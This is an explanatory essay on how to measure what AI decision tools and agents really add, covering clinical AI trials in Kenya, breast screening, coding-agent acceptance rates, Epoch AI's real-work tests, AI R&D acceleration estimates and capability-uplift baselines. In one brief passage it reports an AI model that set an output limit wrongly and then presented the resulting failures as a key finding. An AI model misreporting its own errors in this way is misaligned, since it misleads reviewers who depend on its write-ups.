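When a score above a cut-off triggers an action, researchers can compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the action. This design, called regression discontinuity, can use ordinary records if the organisation kept the scores. But the result applies only to people near the cut-off, and high-risk patients far above it, for example, may respond quite differently.

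Researchers can also test a new model on case data from an old trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed Llama 3 on cases that a judge had decided years before the model existed. This gives a range for how well the model would do if it decided cases alone. It doesn't show how judges would respond to the model's advice, because no judge in the trial saw it.

Some results remain useful after the model is no longer in use. If cash bail changes the behaviour of only 5% of arrested people in Dane County, then bail decisions based on a much better predictor could still affect the behaviour of only that 5%. This estimate would have been useful before anyone paid for a new system. Findings about how people treat advice may not stay accurate as long, because people may trust a better or more fluent system more.

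An organisation that expects frequent updates could also run a small permanent trial, withholding advice in a random 10% of cases. Each new version would then have a comparison group from its first day. Staff would still see advice in the other 90% of cases, so their reactions would be close to those under full adoption. In the earlier example of the judge who gets used to the advice, suppose the judge's reliance grows steadily with exposure. The measured rise in cash bail would then be about 5.6 points, compared with 6 under full adoption and 4 in a trial that splits cases evenly. But the cases without advice would be a less reliable baseline, because people who rarely work without the system may lose some of their earlier skill.

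## From better decisions to better outcomes

Better decisions improve outcomes only if they lower the risk for the people concerned. A rough calculation is

fall in bad outcomes = share of cases with a better decision × average fall in risk in those cases

If a tool improves the decision in 100 of every 1,000 visits, and each improvement lowers the patient's risk of a bad outcome by two percentage points, the tool prevents two bad outcomes. Reviewers who read the notes could easily spot the 100 better decisions, but a researcher who looked only at patient outcomes would struggle to detect two fewer bad ones.

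Process measures record what staff do, such as whether they make the right diagnosis, while outcome measures record what happens to the patient. Two studies used both to evaluate AI Consult, a tool Penda Health developed for its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients at these clinics see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma.

### Fewer errors at Penda Health

AI Consult runs in the background of the patient record. It sends what the officer has typed to a language model, GPT-4o, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a message, which the officer has to acknowledge but can do so without changing the plan.

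*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda had randomly given it to half the officers at each of 15 clinics. The researchers worked for Penda, the county government and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o and funded the study. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

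| Errors in | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These results cover the last seven weeks of the study. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda then coached the officers and told them how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. That share stayed at about 40% among the other officers, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing them alerts.

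The reductions imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they weren't feeling better. Even if treatment errors caused all of those poor outcomes, more than nine in ten visits with an error didn't lead to one.

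If errors caused all the poor outcomes, and the errors avoided were typical, a 13% reduction in errors would lower the rate of poor outcomes from 4.3% to about 3.8%. This matches the observed figure, but some patients stay ill despite good care, so chance probably explains part of the difference. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome on record.

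The ratings have weaknesses too. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference. Longer notes could also create a false difference, because raters may have mistaken better notes for better care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. When Korom and colleagues had two language models repeat the ratings, the reduction in treatment errors rose to between 19% and 22%. The researchers suggest that the increase may be because a language model had already checked the notes.

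### The same tool in a randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool's effect on patient outcomes at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomised officers instead of patients, to keep officers from applying what they learned from the tool to patients in the control group. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 officers, 52 of whom had the tool.

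The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed about as often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) as without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%).

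After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the group with the tool had more failures.

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

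The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, slightly against the tool. But the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 8.6% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, this imbalance can reverse the overall comparison. An invented trial with two clinics shows how.

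| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 70 of 1,750 (4.0%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 18 of 2,250 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 88 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the group with the tool has more failures overall because more of its patients come from the first clinic. Comparing patients within each clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.79.

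The adjusted ratio is the better estimate for the real trial, and it came from the main analysis. But adjustment moved the ratio from 1.08 to 0.77, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the earlier study, would probably have made the groups more alike.

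### Where the benefit may have gone

Officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Officers got no extra incentives to follow the advice during the trial, whereas the largest gains in the 2025 study came after Penda began coaching.

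Most patients would have recovered without the officers' better decisions. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure with or without the tool, so better decisions could rarely prevent one.

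Some decisions help only if someone follows them up. Officers classified about half of the adults they checked as at risk of diabetes, but tested only 5% to 6% of those. Among patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the group with the tool and 24% in the other group. The main benefit of treatment, fewer strokes and heart attacks, takes much longer than 14 days to appear.

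Correct treatment can also have little effect. Patients may stop taking their medicine, or the best available drug may shorten an illness by only a day. Some improvements in care, such as not prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, carry little immediate benefit for the patient and can even look like failures. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge care partly by whether they get the medicines they expect.

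Decisions may also have improved less than the panel's ratings imply. Agweyu and colleagues checked specific decisions and found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. In Kano, reviewers of written notes saw more improvement than did the physicians who had examined the patients.

Finally, the control group may have learned from the tool, because its officers worked alongside colleagues who had it. Penda's earlier rollout had also ended only four days before the trial began, so unless the trial kept the same groups, some control officers had recently used the tool for weeks. During that rollout, the share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes without its help.

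### A ceiling on the effect

An evaluator can estimate before a trial how much a tool could possibly achieve. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients, a different decision would prevent a third of those failures, and the tool changes half of those decisions. The failure rate then falls to

2% × (1 − 1/3 × 1/2) = 1.67%

The tool prevents one failure in six, or about three per 1,000 patients. Even if it changed all of those decisions, the failure rate would fall only to 1.33%.

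A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Change to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Treatment errors fall from 57% to 50% | 800 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1.67% | 25,000 |

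The first row shows why researchers so often rely on process measures. None of the three figures accounts for clustering, the similarity between patients seen by the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for it by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5. Doing the same here would raise the last figure to about 38,000 per group.

The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a larger fall than the ceiling allows. If the tool changed half of the relevant decisions, failures would fall to 1.67%, and with about 4,700 patients per group, the trial had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting that. If the tool changed a fifth of those decisions, failures would fall to 1.87%, and a trial would need about 167,000 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering.

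Hospitalisation and death are less open to interpretation than treatment failure, but they are even rarer, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Simulations after the trial indicated that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR it would take about 139,000.

One solution is to study patients at higher risk. If treatment failed for 10% of them and the tool again prevented one failure in six, about 4,700 patients per group would be enough before allowing for clustering. The result would apply only to higher-risk patients, but the tool may matter most for them.

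### No effect, or too few patients to tell

The trial's confidence interval runs from about 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. It narrowly excludes a halving of the odds. The fall to 1.67% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.83, which is well inside the interval. Agweyu and colleagues write in their summary that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", but they are more accurate in their discussion, where they write that the data can't rule out smaller effects.

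If a much larger trial had found an odds ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.03, that would be evidence of no effect, because any remaining benefit or harm would be too small to matter for most purposes. An interval from 0.55 to 1.08 leaves open whether the tool prevents many failures or none. Similarly, the trial found no serious harm caused by the tool, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

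Penda still has to decide whether to use the tool. The language model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which works out at $8 per failure prevented. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, although the researchers chose that comparison after the trial. These figures leave out the cost of software, training and officers' time. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups of the trial, but in the 2025 study visits took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

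A company that already has digital records can reasonably keep a cheap tool that probably helps a little. A health ministry that would first have to buy computers for every clinic has more reason to wait for better evidence.

### Interval cancers in 106,000 women

Breast screening is one of the few areas where researchers have measured the outcomes of AI-supported decisions on a large scale. In the MASAI trial, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, but even this increase took a large trial to establish. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, detection among the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

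Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more isn't necessarily better. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

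The ratio is 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI-supported screening no worse if the interval excluded an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. This supports a stronger conclusion than a non-significant result alone would, but it doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, even though Lund University used the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. By the formula above, confirming a 12% reduction would take more than a million women.

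The trial found a significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, which is about two-thirds of the gain.

AI support found about 74 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and finding them two years earlier could still help. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers suggest a genuine benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. There were also fewer large interval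 cancers with AI, 38 compared with 48. These results are encouraging, but the trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die.

The result is useful even without proof of fewer interval cancers, because AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. If a change saves that much work, a health service may only need to know that patients do no worse. Penda's tool doesn't save officers any time, so the case for it depends on whether it improves care.

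### Better predictions or more help

If better decisions have little effect on outcomes, the money might do more good by helping more people. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who wasn't involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI may have its biggest impact on access to care, which the trial didn't study.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) offers a way to compare the two uses of money. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can screen a share α of that population, starting with the people its model ranks as most in need. The system's value V is the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens. In this setup, a false positive, meaning someone who is screened but doesn't need help, does no harm except to use up capacity.

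The prediction-access ratio (PAR) compares the gain from screening more people with the gain from better predictions:

PAR = [V(α + Δα, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + ΔR²) − V(α, R²)]

R² is the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the model explains. The agency should screen more people if the cost of the extra screening, divided by the cost of the better model, is less than the PAR. Otherwise it should improve the model.

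If outcomes and predictions follow a normal distribution,

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cut-off on the normal curve. Φ₂ is the chance that a person falls below both the cut-off for predictions and the cut-off for actual outcomes, when predictions and outcomes have a correlation of √R². The table applies this formula to an agency looking for the worst-off 15%.

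| Share screened | R² | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 32.1% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 46.9% |
| 15% | 0.25 | 38.5% |

Screening another 10% of the population adds 14.8 percentage points, while raising R² by 0.10 adds 6.4, so the PAR is about 2.3. The agency should expand screening unless it costs more than 2.3 times as much as the better model.

More generally, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that small increases in capacity help at least as much as equal increases in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up 3% to 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than that group. Better prediction matters most when the model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and capacity matches the size of the worst-off group.

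They tested these ideas on German records of 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 people. Their model predicted how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year. Screening 10% of jobseekers would have found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% would have found 56%, compared with the formula's 47%. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers.

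A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at highest risk. An office could make up the difference by screening more people, and caseworkers would find the tree easier to understand.

The PAR compares steps of 0.10 in capacity and in R², but one step may be harder to achieve than the other. An office can hire caseworkers, but it may be unable to raise R² from 0.15 to 0.25 at any price if unemployment depends largely on luck. However, caseworkers need a salary every year, while most of the cost of improving a model may come at the start. Neither more caseworkers nor a better model will reduce unemployment if the training courses on offer don't work.

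Waiting for better predictions can also mean acting too late. Suppose 20 of 100 students are at high risk, and half of them will drop out by next term. The college has 20 places on a support programme. If it acts now on a rough prediction, 12 of the places go to high-risk students. If it waits a term for a perfect prediction, only 10 high-risk students are left to help.

*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that the ranking of people by risk can get worse over time while the prediction for each person improves. The people at highest risk are the easiest to identify and tend to leave first, so those who remain are harder to tell apart. In their model, the case for acting early is stronger when risks vary more between people and when the budget is larger.

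## Coding and research agents, from passed tests to accepted work

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs programs to complete a task. It does the work itself, unlike a sepsis alert or a risk score, which advises someone who then acts. A person still has to decide whether to accept the result, repair it or throw it away. The baseline is usually a developer doing the task by hand, but sometimes nobody would have done the task without the agent.

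The usual score for a coding agent is its pass rate, the share of tasks on which its code passes automated tests. This can overstate how useful the agent is, because tests rarely check whether code is readable or fits the rest of the project, and the score leaves out the time someone spends reviewing the code. It can also understate the agent's usefulness, because a benchmark often allows only one attempt, while a developer can send work back with comments. The score also doesn't count the tasks people take on only because they have an agent.

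### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues (reported problems) from 12 open-source software projects. In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, would accept changes that pass the benchmark's tests. METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

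The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of these, so even good work can fail a review, perhaps because reviewers differ or standards have changed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if an agent's changes pass the tests on 60 of 100 issues and maintainers accept 24, the adjusted acceptance rate is 24% divided by 0.68, or about 35%. The adjustment narrows the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate from 36 percentage points to 25. METR's actual average gap was similar, at 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it.

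METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 81%, and over that range the gap in the example varies from 16 to 30 points. The tests seem to reject few acceptable changes. In a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, maintainers found acceptable ones for only one of 27 issues.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the problem at all. Developers can often tidy up a working change faster than they can debug a broken one. The share of changes that both passed the tests and satisfied maintainers hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus. But on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one failed only on code quality, which is progress that an acceptance rate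 may not show.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after reviewers comment. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the usual automated checks, although METR made the review more lenient by telling them to ignore missing tests.

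The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate could be quite different for current agents. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but this difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

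An acceptance rate is still a score, because nobody measured what the maintainers would have achieved without the agents. The Remote Labor Index has the same limitation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index counts the freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

### Review, repair and skipped tasks

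The value of an agent's draft depends on how long people take to review it and what they do if it isn't good enough. In the table, a developer needs 60 minutes to make a change by hand and 15 minutes to review the agent's version. The pass rate and acceptance rate are the same as in the earlier example.

| Assumption | Accepted | Repaired in 20 minutes | Discarded and redone by hand | Average time |
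|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | – | – | 60 minutes |
| Every change that passes the tests is good enough | 60% | 0% | 40% | 39 minutes |
| Maintainers' standards apply | 35% | 0% | 65% | 54 minutes |
| The same, but half of the rejected changes are repairable | 35% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 41 minutes |

Someone who relied on the pass rate would expect to save 21 minutes per change. With the acceptance rate, the saving is only 6 minutes, though repairs raise it to 19. If repair isn't possible, the agent saves time only when the acceptance rate exceeds the review time divided by the time to do the work by hand, here 15/60 or 25%. For a change that an expert could make in 20 minutes, the required rate is 75%. At a 35% acceptance rate, asking the agent first would lengthen that job to 28 minutes.

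Repairs may be harder than assumed in the table. METR also asked maintainers how much progress each change made towards an acceptable one. Even when it counted every change rated above 80%, the models' scores were roughly half their pass rates.

The table also leaves out work that nobody would have done by hand. A minor bug might take three hours to fix when the fix is worth only one hour of a developer's time, so without an agent the bug stays. If the developer can fix it in 20 minutes with an agent, the gain is worth 40 minutes. A comparison of working times would overstate the gain as two hours and 40 minutes, and a study limited to tasks that developers would have done anyway would miss it.

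### Trials with and without AI

METR (2026) has also run two trials that estimate a counterfactual. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, then compared how long the tasks took. The first trial used tools from February to June 2025. The second began in August 2025 and covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

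| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown in the first trial surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later suggested that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the result slightly less surprising. The developers' experience may also have contributed to the slowdown, because someone who knows a project well can often make a change quickly by hand and gains less from a draft that needs checking.

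The second trial's estimates point towards faster work, but both intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

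Withholding such tasks removes the cases in which AI makes the most difference. Consider a developer with 100 tasks:

| | Tasks | Hours each by hand | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 90 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Tasks that suit AI very well | 10 | 20 | 2 |

All 100 tasks would take 380 hours by hand and 191 with AI, about half as long. If the developer leaves the last ten out of the trial, the measured reduction is 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it only makes the two groups comparable among the tasks that developers submit.

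The size of the missing effect also depends on how researchers average task times. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), METR appears to have analysed the logarithm of each task's completion time, which gives every task the same weight regardless of length. With all 100 tasks in the example, that method would find a reduction of about 24%, even though total working time falls by 50%. The 50% figure is correct only if the developer would really have spent 200 hours on the last ten tasks.

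TFD looked for signs of larger effects in the data METR did collect. AI reduced the time per task by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. TFD then assumed that half of the work was missing from the data and resembled the most favourable cases in the trial, and estimated an overall reduction of about 20%. TFD meant this estimate to be high, but it could still be too low if the withheld tasks were like the one that would take two hours instead of 20.

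Other problems affected the second trial. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

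METR is considering other designs. If each developer used AI for everything or for nothing, they would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, but they would be doing work they hadn't planned to do. In early December 2026, METR's home page still featured the trial of early-2025 tools and no newer trial with developers. The clearest estimate of the counterfactual therefore comes from a trial of tools that are at least a year and a half old.

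### Real tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has more recently tested models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. On every task, the work would still have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

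One error arose because GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the write-up might have accepted this false result, because finding the mistake required checking how the experiment worked. The time needed to repair such a draft therefore depends more on how hard its errors are to find than on how many requirements it meets.

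In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. An organisation that chose between them by the index would not have known about the 17-point difference on this kind of work. Epoch's tasks are few and specific to one small research group, so the models could rank differently elsewhere.

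These percentages are also scores, which compare the models' work with what Epoch expects of its staff. They don't measure how long employees would take with and without a model's draft. An employee might finish sooner by starting from work that meets 82% of the requirements, even though Epoch couldn't publish it as it stands.

One task did change how Epoch works. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch also dropped the task from the test, which makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do. But the average then leaves out work that AI has already taken over. Like the tasks missing from METR's trial, this is the work where AI helps most.

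### Right once or right every time

A person can stop reviewing an agent's work only if the agent is reliable enough or its mistakes do little harm. Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try, which is a poor guide to whether it will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

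The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%. But when a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The models evidently had the necessary abilities but didn't always use them successfully. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

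Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were likely to reveal such failures. The first question in each group had to be one that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four tries, so these models are probably more reliable on ordinary easy questions. The benchmark also tests single questions instead of the long series of steps an agent takes. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each step right would complete 20 steps correctly only 54% of the time if its errors were independent. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the actual figure could be much higher.

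The longer a model's work takes to check, the more reliable the model needs to be. Epoch could automate part of its chart-making with a model that succeeds most of the time, because a person can usually see quickly whether a basic chart is acceptable. The flawed pilot experiment would have taken much longer to check. For work like that, raising a model's success rate from 90% to 97% may save little time if the reviewer still has to examine everything to find the 3% that fail.

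### Faster progress at Anthropic

One important estimate of what agents add to research concerns AI development itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks working with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

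The main published measurement is that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before. This index includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included.

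The acceleration is a trend in scores, and to estimate how much of it AI caused, METR had to judge how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.3.

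Nobody can observe Anthropic without AI over the same months, so this counterfactual is much less certain than one from a randomised trial. METR had a lot of other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The calculation also uses a benchmark index as its outcome, so even if AI has doubled the rate at which scores rise, the models' usefulness for work like Epoch's may be growing at a different rate.

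The effect on individual researchers could be larger than the effect on overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a METR employee who didn't work on the assessment, estimates it in two steps. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, and AI researchers mainly improve the methods. If each normally contributes half of progress, and the contribution of computing power doesn't change, then doubling the total requires methods to improve three times as fast:

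0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. In the second step, she accounts for the computing power researchers also need to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour, so making them improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as progress continues.

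This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five. Cotra notes that a tenfold effect is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

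The amount of code that researchers produce is a more objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR considers a researcher who used to spend half their time on work other than coding. If AI can't speed up that other work, each piece of code requires a fixed amount of it, and no code is wasted, then even instant coding could only double the researcher's code output. A larger increase would mean either that AI is also speeding up the other work or that some of the extra code is less useful. One commenter described the second possibility at their company, where AI lets people test more product ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

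## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the help an actor already has

Developers also test AI models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A high score on one of these dangerous-capability evaluations is worrying, but like a high score in medicine or coding, it doesn't show how much the model changes what people can do. A model adds to the danger only if people can do more harm with it than they already could with search engines, existing AI models and help from other people.

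Researchers often use "uplift" to mean the help a model adds to what an actor already has. Suppose 5% of beginners complete a difficult procedure with a search engine, and 6% complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is one percentage point, even if the model answers 90% of exam questions about the procedure correctly. The uplift could be zero for someone who can already ask an expert.

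### Baselines in the safety frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds and list the precautions for each. A threshold for how much a model helps people needs a baseline, and the frameworks use different baselines.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model's biological or chemical capability as "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, keeps this wording. It also has a lower tier for models that offer little advantage over public information or search engines, but gives no date for that baseline.

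The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make known types of weapon, and it doesn't give a baseline for that help. The higher one covers novel weapons. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

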